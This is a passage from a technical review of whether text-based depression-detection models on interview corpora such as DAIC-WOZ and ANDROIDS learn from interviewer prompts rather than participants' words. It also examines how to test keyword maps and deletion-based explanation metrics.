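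Next, the map divides each interview into steps. Suppose it uses 100 steps and plots the proportion of one speaker's words in each step that are keywords. Ellie has about two words per step, so one keyword gives a density of around 50%. A participant has about six, so one keyword gives 16%. Ellie's map will then be mostly blanks and bright patches, while the participant's will have many faint patches. This is close to the published contrast between "narrow, high-contrast" interviewer bands and low-contrast participant activity. The published maps may use a different number of steps, but shorter transcripts always give coarser densities.

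Finally, a percentage timeline stretches short interviews and compresses long ones. One minute takes up 14% of a 7-minute DAIC-WOZ session but only 3% of a 33-minute one. If the percentage is based on time, interruptions also move the marks. A question ten minutes into a 16-minute interview falls at 63%, but a four-minute interruption before it would push it to 70%. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) excludes ten DAIC-WOZ sessions with known faults, including long interruptions and missing interviewer turns. Where Ellie's turns are missing from a transcript, her map has blank space unrelated to the participant's depression or the model.

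### Comparison maps

Several comparisons could show whether a pattern is learned or an artefact of construction. Neither Burdisso and colleagues nor Watawana and colleagues report any of the comparisons below for their maps, so the results given are predictions based on how the network works.

The most informative check would be to shuffle the "depressed" and "control" labels among the training interviews, retrain the network and draw the map again. Sarpong and Commey describe this as a standard check on explanation methods, because an explanation that stays the same after the shuffle cannot reflect what the model learned from the labels. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method used mainly for images, failed this check. An explanation method needs to pass it, but passing doesn't prove that its explanations are useful.

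For the interview maps, the labels should be shuffled before the words are selected, because the labels also determine which words the network receives. Ellie's maps would probably still have narrow bands, since the script fixes the position of almost any word she uses. But the bands should move from one shuffle to the next, and the difference between depressed and control columns should disappear in the development interviews. If the bands stayed in the same place, the likely reason would be unusually varied wording in that part of the script. In the training interviews, some difference between the groups would remain even with shuffled labels, and its size would show how much of the published difference comes from fitting the word list to those same interviews.

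A second version of the test would shuffle the labels after word selection, to check how much training affects the map. Training may have barely changed the network from its random starting point. If two networks with the same starting point and word list, one trained on real labels and the other on shuffled labels, produced nearly the same keywords, training would have contributed little to the map.

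With 99 shuffles, the real map would have a 1 in 100 chance of showing a larger group difference than all of them by luck. Burdisso and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each model, so repeating the whole search for every shuffle would take 9,900 training runs per speaker. This is practical because the networks are very small.

Matching keyword frequency needs no model training. For each of Ellie's keywords, a researcher would pick another of her words that occurs about as often and in about as many interviews, and plot the substitutes. If random sets of substitutes form equally narrow bands, the narrowness comes from the script. To compare the speakers, the researcher could limit both keyword lists to words that occur in, say, 20 to 40 of the training interviews.

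Vocabulary size is also easy to match. Both networks could use the same method to select 100 words each. Of the fixed sizes Burdisso and colleagues tried, only 100 is smaller than Ellie's vocabulary. If the participant-only map remained diffuse and the interviewer-only map remained concentrated, the difference in vocabulary size could not be the reason.

Shuffling the order of turns would show how much of the pattern comes from the script's sequence. Because the graph network does not use word order, shuffling would remove only the alignment between interviews and leave the effective number of turns in each interview unchanged. Longformer would have to be retrained on the shuffled transcripts for this comparison. If its score on new interviews did not drop, position had added little.

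The last comparison arranges the map by question instead of on a percentage timeline. Each row would be one of Ellie's 191 prompts, and each answer would go in the same row as the question before it. The map would also need to show how many people heard each question, because a follow-up that only 20 participants heard would otherwise seem to contain very little evidence. Arranging the map by question should make the interviewer's bands sharper in ANDROIDS, where similar questions come at different times.

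It could also reveal concentration in the participant-only maps, if most of the keywords were in answers to a few questions. One reason to doubt this for DAIC-WOZ is that Ellie's bands are visible on the percentage timeline, so clusters in the answers to those questions should be visible too. That holds only if both maps share a timeline. If each map's timeline is based only on its own speaker's words, differences in talkativeness could blur the participants' clusters much more than Ellie's bands, because the standard deviation of the word count is 52% of the mean for participants and 14% for Ellie.

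### What a band or a spread supports

A narrow band is evidence that words the network associates with depression occur at similar points in many interviews. It doesn't show that those few turns decided the output, because the marks look the same whatever the weights are. The difference between depressed and control columns in the development interviews is better evidence than the narrowness of the band. Both groups follow the same general script, so its fixed order alone cannot explain why one group's columns have many marks and the other's are mostly blank. But the development split has only 12 depressed participants and 23 controls, and the researchers also used it to choose the networks.

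A diffuse map is harder to interpret, but it may be correct, because evidence in language can be widely spread. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) measures how much each earlier sentence helps to predict later text. About 90% of nearby sentences helped, and 55–60% still did beyond 500 tokens, though about half would appear to help if their effects were random. The influence faded smoothly with distance and did not come from a few key sentences. In transcripts of TED talks, a sentence's position made no difference after accounting for distance. If depression affects a person's word choice throughout an interview, a good model of depression should produce a diffuse map.

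Noise also makes a map look diffuse. If a network has learned dozens of chance associations, its map will mark words throughout the interview, and equal marks make those words look as important as real cues. The participant-only network's much lower score on the test split suggests that noise is at least part of the explanation. Training the network several times would help separate real cues from chance associations, since real cues should be marked in most runs and chance associations in only some.

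A map can also look diffuse because the explanation method is unselective. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied several methods to the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, as it answered 350 questions whose answers appeared word for word in short passages. One method, attention rollout, combines attention over every path through the model's layers, which can spread credit over many words. The paper's own method multiplies together the strongest attention each word receives in each layer. Each method was scored on how well it ranked the answer's words above the rest of the passage, where 1 is perfect. Rollout scored 0.147, barely better than the 0.113 for random scores, while the paper's method scored 0.601 on the same model, so rollout's poor result came from the method.

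Some of the sharper method's contrast comes from its arithmetic. It mixes each attention value with a constant (0.8 times the value, plus 0.2) before multiplying across the layers. A word with a maximum attention of 0.3 in every layer gets 0.44 per layer, and a word with 0.2 gets 0.36. Over 32 layers, that difference grows to a factor of about 600. How sharp or diffuse a map looks is therefore not evidence of its accuracy, and only the ranking of the answer words shows that this method did better.

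Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two explanations is informative about the model only when the methods share basic choices. By that standard, the contrast between the two speakers' maps is more informative than a comparison between different methods would be, because the same kind of network and the same keyword rule produced both maps. The word lists, word frequencies and transcript lengths still differ, and nobody has measured how much of the contrast would remain if they were matched.

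## Experiments that hide one speaker or half the interview

Researchers can withhold part of each interview, train a model on the rest and measure how well it still separates depressed participants from controls in new interviews. The result does not depend on the thresholds, vocabulary or layout chosen for a keyword map. Burdisso and colleagues ran this test on DAIC-WOZ in 2024, hiding first one speaker and then half the conversation. Watawana and colleagues repeated the speaker comparison on all three corpora in 2026.

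The researchers train one model on only the participants' turns and another, with the same architecture but trained from scratch, on only the interviewers' turns. They test each model on the same speaker's turns from other interviews. Because the training and test text are of the same kind, this design avoids the broken sentences that result from deleting words from a trained model's input.

### Information that is available and information that a model uses

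A high interviewer-only score shows that the interviewer's turns contain enough information to predict the label, but a model given the whole conversation may not use that information. In the invented interview about sleep and therapy, the participant's "Yes, two years ago" and the interviewer's "Do you still go to therapy now?" both reveal the diagnosis. A participant-only model could learn from the first and an interviewer-only model from the second. A model given both speakers' turns could rely on either or both, and the single-speaker scores would be the same in every case.

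Low scores are ambiguous too, because some information exists only in the combination of question and answer. Suppose a study has equal numbers of depressed participants and controls, and the interviewer asks half of each group "Do you sleep well?" and the other half "Do you feel down?" Depressed participants answer no to the first and yes to the second, and controls do the opposite. A model given only the questions or only the answers is right half the time, while a model given both is always right. A single-speaker experiment would miss this information, which is the strongest reason to include the interviewer.

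### The 2024 scores on DAIC-WOZ

Burdisso and colleagues tested the graph network and Longformer on the 35 development interviews. They also combined each pair of participant-only and interviewer-only models, labeling a participant "depressed" only if both models did.

| Macro F1, development split | Participant only | Interviewer only | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
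| Longformer | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The combined graph networks had the highest score anyone had reported on this corpus from text alone. The rule for combining two models can only remove "depressed" labels. It helps when the models wrongly label different people as depressed and hurts when they miss different depressed people, which explains why it raised one score and lowered the other.

These differences involve very few people. With 12 depressed participants and 23 controls, only one combination of errors reproduces each model's published F1 scores for the two classes. The graph network made five errors with the participant's words, four with the interviewer's and three with the two combined, so each improvement is a single interview. Longformer made nine, five and six, a gap of four interviews between the two speakers. Even if the interviewer-only Longformer was right about everyone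 the participant-only version got right, plus four more, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.125, the chance of four coin tosses all landing the same way.

Keeping the best of 100 trials for each model also inflates the scores. If a model's true accuracy were 70%, its measured accuracy on 35 interviews would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the best of 100 independent trials would reach about 89%. The real inflation is smaller because trials on the same interviews are far from independent. It affects the scores for both speakers, but not necessarily equally, because a model whose results vary more between trials gains more from keeping the best one.

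The second experiment divided each interview into two equal parts and trained Longformer on one part at a time.

| Macro F1, development split | Interviewer only | Participant only |
|---|---|---|
| Whole interview | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| First half | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Second half | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The second half of the interviewer's script was as useful as the whole script, and the first half was much less useful. This result supports the band after the midpoint in the keyword maps, using a different architecture and no keyword rule. But the halves differ in content as well as position, so the result does not mean that Longformer learned to attend to late turns.

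A model given either half of the participant's side of the interview scored about the same as a model given all of it. This result only partly fits the idea that evidence is spread throughout the interview. If the two halves contained separate clues, a model given both should have done better than a model given one. Either the clues in the two halves are largely the same or the model could not use the longer text.

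Missing text may have lowered the score on the participants' words, but it is unlikely to be the main reason the score was low. Burdisso and colleagues used a small version of Longformer with "1024" in its name, which is its limit in tokens and well below the participants' average of 1,606. If the researchers cut each transcript at the limit, as is usual, the "whole interview" model lost the end of most participants' transcripts, while Ellie's much shorter ones fit easily. But Watawana and colleagues later tried a version with a limit of 4,096 as well, and the better of the two still scored only 0.71 on the participants' words.

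### Three corpora and two test splits

In 2024 the labels for the DAIC-WOZ test split were not public. The 2026 study includes test results for both English corpora, and these results change the conclusions. The table gives macro F1 for the development data and F1 for the depressed class alone for the test data. ANDROIDS has no separate test split, so its scores are averages over five rounds, each holding out a different fifth of the interviews.

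| Corpus and model | Development: participant | Development: interviewer | Test, depressed class: participant | Test, depressed class: interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 | none | none |
| ANDROIDS, graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 | none | none |
| DAIC-WOZ, Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| DAIC-WOZ, graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| E-DAIC, Longformer | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
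| E-DAIC, graph network | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

On the development data, the interviewer-only model outperforms the participant-only model in five of six comparisons, but on the test data, the participant-only model is better at identifying depressed people in three of four.

Macro F1 on the test splits is also mixed. On DAIC-WOZ, Longformer scores 0.53 with only the interviewer's turns and 0.68 with only the participant's, while the graph network does slightly better with the interviewer (0.62 against 0.59). On E-DAIC, Longformer does better with the interviewer (0.56 against 0.40), although 0.40 is about what a classifier would score by labelling everybody "control". Watawana and colleagues state that the interviewer-only versions of both architectures match or outperform the participant-only ones on the E-DAIC test split. That does not hold for the graph network on the depressed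 class, which is the class a screening tool is meant to detect.

The DAIC-WOZ figures again depend on a few people, since the test split has 14 depressed participants and 33 controls. The published scores imply that the participant-only Longformer made 12 errors and identified 7 of the 14 depressed people, while the interviewer-only model made 16 errors and identified 3. The gap of four interviews is the same size as in 2024 but in the opposite direction, and chance could explain it just as easily. The two graph networks made 19 and 17 errors, more than the 14 that a classifier would make by labelling everybody "control".

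Longformer's development scores also changed between the two papers. On the same 35 interviews, its advantage with the interviewer's words shrank from 12 points to 2 because the interviewer-only model made eight errors in the later paper instead of five. Watawana and colleagues say this reproduces the earlier finding. The direction is the same, but a difference of one interview is weak support for a claim about Longformer.

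They suggest that Longformer may resist the shortcut on DAIC-WOZ because it uses context as well as individual words. The E-DAIC result counts against this, since the same architecture did better there with the interviewer's words. Together, the English results suggest that the interviewer's words hold some information about the label, but they don't establish that those words hold more than the participant's. The high development scores probably overstate how much a model can learn from either speaker.

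### The ANDROIDS gap

The gap in the Italian interviews is too large to attribute to sampling noise. With 116 people, scores of 0.98 and 0.79 correspond to roughly 2 and 24 errors. But such a large advantage is surprising, because the interviewers were instructed to say as little as possible, and the result of another study is very different.

Zhang and Poellabauer (2025), in *Mitigating Interviewer Bias in Multimodal Depression Detection*, trained the interviewer-only graph network on several corpora, also in five rounds. Its F1 was 0.84 on DAIC-WOZ but 0.59 on ANDROIDS and 0.55 on EATD, a Chinese corpus of 162 interviews. They concluded that the network depends on DAIC-WOZ's structured questions and fails where the interviewer's prompts are more generic. Watawana and colleagues, however, report 0.97 for the same kind of network on ANDROIDS.

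The two conclusions cannot both be right as general statements about the corpus. The studies count its participants slightly differently (62 depressed and 54 controls in one, 64 and 52 in the other), but this could explain only a small part of a 38-point difference. Watawana and colleagues also chose the best of several setups on the held-out interviews, which would add some points. A difference this large more likely comes from how the studies prepared the interviewer's text, though neither paper settles the question.

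One possible problem is that speech recognition can turn silence into stock phrases, which is probably where "Thanks for watching!" in E-DAIC comes from. The same may happen in ANDROIDS, where a published excerpt attributes a lone "Grazie" ("thank you") to the interviewer just before the participant goes on describing their family. If depressed participants pause for longer, an interviewer-only model could do very well by picking up on these phrases, without learning anything about the questions.

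The published keywords give little support to this explanation, since the excerpt marks the question about family but not "Grazie". However, these keywords come from the graph network, and the 19-point gap appeared in Longformer, which has no keyword map. Researchers could test the idea by removing every interviewer segment in which nobody speaks and retraining both models.

Another possibility is that the interviewers knew who was a patient and asked patients about family or work differently, even before the patients had said anything revealing. The interviewers' words would then contain information about the diagnosis that did not come from the patients' answers.

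### Language models that have not learned from the labels

All these models learned from interviews labelled for depression, so they could pick up any regularity in Ellie's behaviour, even a meaningless one. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) tested 11 openly available language models that had no such training. Each model read a DAIC-WOZ transcript and estimated the participant's answers to the eight PHQ-8 questions. The models had about 1 to 21 billion parameters and answered without writing out any reasoning.

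The median model had an AUC of 0.59 (0.5 is chance) when given only the interviewer's words. Lin had predicted more than 0.60 before comparing any output with the questionnaire scores. The first analysis gave 0.61, which seemed to confirm the prediction, but it had left out one model without warning because of a failed output. After Lin regenerated that output, the median dropped to 0.59.

Whether the figure is just above or below 0.60 matters very little. With this many people, a single model's AUC of 0.59 has a standard error of about 0.05 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.68. Across all 880 combinations of model, instruction, answer format, scoring rule and choice of transcript (participant only or full dialogue), the median AUC was 0.75. The interviewer's words therefore gave a weak signal, much weaker than the participant's own account. Lin could not repeat the interviewer-only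 test on the second set of interviews, from E-DAIC, because that corpus has transcripts of only the participants.

The trained models' higher development scores do not contradict this. A language model without labels can infer an earlier "yes" from "how long ago were you diagnosed", but it cannot infer that some harmless-looking phrase of Ellie's happens to be more common in depressed participants' interviews. A trained model can learn both, along with coincidences in the 107 training interviews. The two kinds of score use different measures, so the difference between them would not show how much comes from each source. Larger models might also infer more from the questions than these did.

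Lin also compared ratings of the participant's speech alone with ratings of the full dialogue, keeping everything else the same. To separate changes in ranking from changes in overall strictness, Lin selected the same number of top-scoring people under each version. Adding the interviewer changed the decision for a median of 17% of participants. With 57 of 189 people selected, about 16 people, more than a quarter of the list, drop off and 16 others replace them. At the fixed threshold of 10 points, adding the interviewer changed 11% of decisions.

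Two other choices changed more than 17% of selections. Reversing the answer letters, so that A stood for "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed 21%, although this has no clinical meaning. Using a different model changed 25%. The interviewer's words clearly affected which people the models selected, though on average they made almost no difference to the severity ratings. We can't tell from the 17% whether the words clarified the answers, provided a shortcut or simply disturbed an unstable rating.

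### How a question carries an earlier answer

An interviewer's words can predict depression even when the interviewer has no opinion about the participant, because follow-up questions reveal what the participant has said. Suppose 12 of the 30 depressed people in the training split and 8 of the 77 controls say they have had a diagnosis. Ellie then asks those 20 people, and nobody else, whether they still go to therapy. A model with only Ellie's words can select the same 20 people by looking for the therapy question. Of those 20, 60% are depressed, compared with 28% of the whole split.

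If Ellie's follow-ups depend on a participant's depression only through what the participant has said, they can't contain more information about it than the participant's words do. An interviewer-only model can still score higher because the information is easier to learn from Ellie's follow-ups. Participants can say yes in many ways, such as "a long time ago" or "unfortunately", and even a plain "yes" is ambiguous without its question. Ellie's follow-up has nearly the same wording every time. With only 107 interviews to learn from, a model will find one fixed sentence much easier to use than dozens of varied answers.

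This limit applies to everything the interviewer could hear and see, which is more than the transcript contains. The person controlling Ellie may have responded to a flat voice or a long pause, and the choice of prompt would then carry information that is missing from the participant's text. The limit also doesn't hold for interviewers who know the diagnosis in advance. In either case, the interviewer's text could contain more information than the participant's text.

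Participants' answers can also reveal what the interviewer asked. In the DAIC-WOZ interview discussed earlier, Ellie asks about therapy and the participant answers, "no i haven't gone to therapy". Participants who aren't asked about therapy have less reason to use the word, so a model trained only on participants' turns can learn the same shortcut from their replies. Watawana and colleagues recommend isolating the participant's turns, which prevents a model from reading the follow-ups directly but does not remove their influence on the replies.

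A similar concern arises in dementia research, where Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MindBridge*, cite earlier evidence that an interviewer's speech can influence automatic assessments. Their own tool interviews people about their day, using a language model to write follow-up questions. When ten adults tried a typed version, the follow-ups prompted them to add details but sometimes assumed events or feelings they had not mentioned, which they then had to correct before continuing. The trial did not measure any effect on a dementia classifier, but it shows how an interviewer's mistake can lead participants to use words they would not otherwise have used.

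### Context or shortcut

Many researchers include the interviewer's questions on purpose. *HiQuE* (2024) distinguishes the routine questions in an interview from their follow-ups and learns how important each one is. Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Depression in Screening Interviews from Interactive Multi-Theme Collaboration*, use a language model to extract what the dialogue says about family, work, mental health and medical history. Clinicians also read the answers together with the questions, since a "yes" or "not really" can't be interpreted without its question.

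Watawana and colleagues argue, by contrast, that improvements credited to "context" may come from the script's follow-up prompts and not from a better understanding of the answers. Burdisso and colleagues collected results from earlier papers, in which models that used only the participant's side scored between 0.60 and 0.84, and those that also used Ellie's prompts scored between 0.77 and 0.96. This comparison gives reason to suspect that the prompts explain the gains but doesn't confirm it, because the papers differed in many other respects, including whether they used audio and video.

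High scores for whole-dialogue models cannot alone show how much of the result depends on the participant. Zhao and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.94 on DAIC-WOZ, which drops to 0.81 without the mental-health theme and to 0.87 without the work theme. Each theme can draw on both questions and answers, so removing one does not separate the interviewer's contribution from the participant's. In *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection*, Vyalla, Prasad and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the interviewer shortcut and add explicit markers for signs such as hopelessness or fatigue. Their model still represents every utterance in the session, and it has a macro F1 of 0.90 on DAIC-WOZ and 0.71 on E-DAIC.

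Zhang and Poellabauer's comparison is fairer because they ran many published models under the same five-round procedure. On DAIC-WOZ, the five earlier models that used only the participant's speech and text had an average F1 of 0.76, as did the seven that combined the participant with the interviewer. The advantage reported in the literature therefore disappeared under the same evaluation. Both groups scored lower on ANDROIDS, by 6 and 7 points respectively, so the drop is not specific to models that use the interviewer's questions, though only the interviewer-only network fell steeply.

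Results from their own model, which used questions, answers and the participant's audio, give some support to each side. Without the questions, its F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.70 on DAIC-WOZ and from 0.73 to 0.65 on ANDROIDS, but only from 0.72 to 0.70 on EATD. The ANDROIDS result favours the context view most. In the same study, the interviewer's words predicted little on their own in that corpus, so their benefit alongside the answers looks like the yes-or-no example above. But the model also uses the questions to represent each turn's place in the interview. Removing that component alone reduced the ANDROIDS score to 0.58, so part of the loss from removing the questions may come from damaging the architecture.

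Zhang and Poellabauer also looked for the shortcut inside a model that receives both speakers. They used a language model to sort the interviewer's prompts into seven types, such as open-ended, supportive and specific probing. They then trained a second classifier to predict each prompt's type from the main model's internal representation, and trained the main model to make those predictions fail. When they removed this training against the classifier, F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.89 on DAIC-WOZ but fell by 3 points on ANDROIDS and 1 on EATD. Information about question types thus helped only in the corpus with Ellie's structured follow-ups, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

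But a version trained without the question types scored 0.83 on DAIC-WOZ, almost the same as the version trained to suppress them. The model may have made little use of question types until training drew attention to them. Even when a corpus contains a shortcut, a model that receives the questions may not use it.

The disagreement is about two kinds of question, those that every participant hears and follow-ups that only some hear. A question everyone hears cannot identify anyone by its presence, so including it can help only by making the answers clearer. A follow-up can also reveal a participant's earlier answers. A direct test would train one model on the participants' words alone, a second on those words plus the questions everyone hears, and a third on the full dialogue. If the second model did better than the first, that would support the context view. If only the third model improved,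 that would suggest the follow-ups were responsible, and replacing each of them with a neutral "tell me more" would show whether their wording mattered. The test would need far more than 35 interviews to detect differences of the size in dispute.

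## Tests that delete the highlighted words

Training a new model on part of each interview shows what information that part contains, whereas deletion tests check whether a particular trained model relies on the words that a map highlights. Researchers delete those words from the input and run the unchanged model again. If the model relied on them, its confidence should fall.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

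The standard versions come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the supporting evidence. Let x be the full text, r the highlighted words, and m the probability that the model gives to its original label. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model loses confidence when the highlighted words are deleted, and low sufficiency, meaning it stays confident when only those words are kept. Comprehensiveness is negative when deleting the highlighted words makes the model more confident. In that case, either the words counted against the label or the deletion disturbed the model in some other way.

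Some researchers reverse the scales, so a published score is hard to interpret without its formula. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) subtracts the fall from 1, so higher sufficiency is better. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), both scores measure how much of the original answer survives, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good.

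The researcher also has to decide how many words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The average DAIC-WOZ interview has 2,173 tokens, so these steps run from 22 tokens to 1,087, and half an interview is too much text to count as keywords. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of language models with some attention layers removed, uses the top 10% to 50%. Sun uses only 1% to 5% for long texts, which is closer to what a keyword map marks. Sun also measures the drop in log probability, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.45 counts the same as one from 0.02 to 0.01.

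Deletion tests favour explanation methods that themselves work by deleting words, such as LIME, which had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets in *ERASER*. The result is fair if the reader cares about the effect of deletion, but it isn't a neutral comparison of LIME with methods such as attention.

### Whole turns and random comparisons

In a conversation, the natural unit to delete is the turn. A researcher ranks the turns by attribution score, deletes the top few, and measures how far the model's output score falls. This has an advantage over deleting scattered words because it leaves the remaining sentences intact.

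Almost any large deletion changes the output, so researchers need to compare the fall in confidence with the fall from deleting a similar amount of randomly chosen text. Suppose three highlighted participant turns contain 150 words, and deleting them lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.60. Deleting randomly chosen participant turns totaling 150 words lowers it to 0.78 on average. The map's choice of turns accounts for 0.18 of the 0.30 fall, and the other 0.12 is the average effect of losing any 150 words. With 100 random draws, the researcher can also count how many lower the confidence to 0.60 or below.

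The random turns should come from the same speaker as the highlighted ones. Three of Ellie's questions may total 20 words, while three answers may total 200, so a comparison across speakers mostly measures the difference in length. Deleting a question also removes the context for its answer, and the fall may reflect that missing context more than any shortcut in the question's wording. It helps to run the test three ways, deleting only the question, only the answer, and both.

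*ERASER* compares each method's word ordering with a random one, which shows when the test works. On movie reviews averaging 774 tokens, where the model was very accurate, LIME scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness against 0.058 for the random ordering, and 0.093 for sufficiency against 0.330. On medical articles averaging 4,761 tokens, where the model was poor (macro F1 of 0.43), comprehensiveness ranged from −0.002 to 0.046 across all orderings, with random at −0.001. DeYoung and colleagues conclude that weak models tend to have weak orderings. The same problem may affect the English depression corpora, where many of the models do badly on new interviews.

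Some researchers divide by the random score instead of subtracting it. In *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), a ratio above 1 means the result is better than random. Ratios are easy to read but unstable when the random score is close to zero, as it was on two of the *ERASER* datasets.

When the model outputs an answer instead of a label, it may not need the conversation. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* tested generated biographies and found that deletion had a limited effect, because the models could write plausible text from memory. Asking about a participant's own week, rather than the usual symptoms of depression, avoids this problem.

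### Repeated evidence

Suppose a participant mentions a diagnosis early in an interview and again half an hour later. A model labels the interview "depressed", and the map ranks the early mention highest.

| Input | Confidence in "depressed" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Whole interview | 0.90 | |
| Without the top turn | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Without the top turn and its restatement | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Only those two turns | 0.86 | 0.04 |

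The model depends heavily on the diagnosis, which the conversation mentions twice. Deleting only the early mention, which the map ranks as most important, hardly changes the model's confidence because the later mention supplies the same fact. Confidence collapses only when both are deleted, so the single deletion makes the map look wrong.

Probabilities near 1 also change slowly for arithmetical reasons, so the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are a useful check. The first deletion lowers them by 0.2 and the second by 2.6. If the two turns had made equal, separate contributions to a saturated score, the two drops would be about the same, so the difference comes from repetition.

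As with the repeated word "tired", Shapley values recover credit that single deletions miss. If deleting only the restatement gives 0.87, leave-one-out scores the two turns at 0.02 and 0.03, which add up to about a tenth of their joint effect of 0.55. The Shapley scores are 0.27 and 0.28, which add up to 0.55.

A long interview may repeat many facts in this way, in follow-up questions as well as in answers. Testing every combination of turns is impractical, since 60 turns make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three. Grouping the turns by fact requires fewer tests. For example, the researcher deletes every turn that mentions or implies the diagnosis, including the interviewer's, and compares the resulting fall with the fall after deleting random groups of turns with the same size and mix of speakers.

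Sufficiency is much less sensitive to repetition. A map that marked only the early mention could score very well on sufficiency and still have a comprehensiveness of 0.02. DeYoung and colleagues make the same distinction for evidence marked by people, who often stop once they have marked enough to justify the label. For some datasets, they paid for a second round of annotation to find the remaining evidence.

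The opposite error occurs when two turns provide evidence only in combination. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.90, and it falls to 0.50 if the diagnosis question, the "yes" or both are deleted. Each single deletion lowers the confidence by 0.40, and adding the two falls gives 0.80, twice the real effect of deleting both. Single deletions therefore understate the effect of repeated evidence and overstate the effect of evidence split between a question and its answer.

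A fixed number of keywords may also cover much less distinct evidence than it seems to, because some of them can be repeats. Zhao and Aletras describe a biomedical abstract in which the top 20% of words included several copies of the same drug's name, along with repeats of "from" and "in".

### Transcripts with holes

The main objection to these tests is that a transcript with words deleted is unlike anything in the model's training data. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argued that altered inputs should resemble the data the model was trained on. Madsen and colleagues later called this requirement validity.

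Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a model that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the image, leaving the tumour visible. They call systematic shifts like this missingness bias. To measure it, they compare how often the model chooses each label on damaged and intact inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the frequencies match. If a model labels 30% of whole interviews "depressed" but only 10% of interviews with half the turns missing, the bias is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7), or about 0.12. Some of that shift may be legitimate, since deleting half an interview removes evidence.

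A bias towards "control" would distort the test results for the two groups in opposite ways. Deleting any words from a depressed participant's interview would lower the model's confidence in "depressed" and make the map look comprehensive. Deleting words from a control participant's interview would raise the model's confidence in "control", so the map would appear to fail the test.

How serious this problem is depends on the model. The depression graph network receives only word counts, so an interview missing three turns looks like a slightly shorter interview. Longformer reads the words in order, so an answer without its question could affect its output. Comparing the results with those from deleting random turns of equal length removes much of the bias, because both deletions leave similar gaps. Researchers have proposed several other remedies, but each changes what the test measures.

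One alternative to deletion is to replace the highlighted words with a neutral phrase, a placeholder or a passage written by a language model. The test then compares the participant's words with the replacement, so the result depends on the replacement chosen. Plausible text is risky in an interview, because a language model given "do you still go to therapy now" in the next turn may write the diagnosis back in. In tests by Sridhar and colleagues, replacement reduced the bias only inconsistently.

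Zhao and Aletras instead set some of the numbers that represent each word to zero, with the share depending on the word's score. In their soft sufficiency test, a word with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its numbers. In their soft comprehensiveness test, it loses about 80%. These tests use the whole range of scores and need no cutoff, but they measure the model's sensitivity to partly erased words, which is different from the effect of leaving those words out of the conversation.

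Zhao and Aletras compared the two kinds of test by counting how often each rated a real explanation above random scores. Soft comprehensiveness did so 53% of the time and ordinary comprehensiveness 39%. For sufficiency, the figures were 46% and 35%. The soft tests are clearly better, but chance would give 50%. Ties count as failures, which may explain some of the shortfall. Even so, both kinds of test are weak ways to judge a single map, and the texts averaged only 18 to 363 tokens.

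Calibration corrects the model's output after the deletion. Sridhar and colleagues fit a formula, Wz + b, where z is the model's raw output, so that the corrected output for an input with parts missing matches the label for the intact input. With two classes, the formula has only six parameters, and they recommend fitting a separate correction for each proportion of missing input. The test then evaluates the model and its correction together. Calibration can overcorrect, because the formula is also fitted to restore the original label when the deletion removed the evidence for it. Their main check on explanation quality used brain scans, where LIME and Shapley explanations had better sufficiency after calibration.

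Training can also make missing text familiar to a model. Madsen and colleagues trained their language model, Steerling-8B, to restore masked words, so a mask has a learned meaning of "no information here". An existing classifier would need further training on masked inputs, and the explanation would then describe the retrained model. When Sridhar and colleagues tried this, the remaining bias was below 0.03 on three sets of medical images but 0.17 and 0.15 on two sets of medical exam questions. They masked each word with a probability of one half, so a given 13-word turn would be fully masked only once in 8,192 passes on average. A model meant for tests that delete whole turns should probably be trained with whole turns masked.

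The most thorough deletion tests retrain the model after removing words. In ROAR (remove and retrain), which Sarpong and Commey consider one of the more defensible tests, researchers delete the top-scoring words from every example, train a fresh model on what is left and measure its accuracy. They then repeat the process with random deletions. If the explanation is good, deleting the top-scoring words should lower accuracy more. KAR (keep and retrain) instead keeps only the top-scoring words. Each model is trained and tested on the same kind of text, so the gaps are no longer unfamiliar input. But even five deletion levels, each with top-scoring and random deletions and five repeats, require training 50 models.

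ROAR measures what information remains in the dataset, which can differ greatly from what the original model used. Suppose the original model relied entirely on the question "do you still go to therapy". A new model trained without that question could learn from "why did you stop" and perform just as well, so a map that correctly highlighted the first question would fail the test. The pattern of deletions can also reveal the label if the researcher deletes more words from depressed participants' interviews than from controls'.

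### Comparing maps at equal retention

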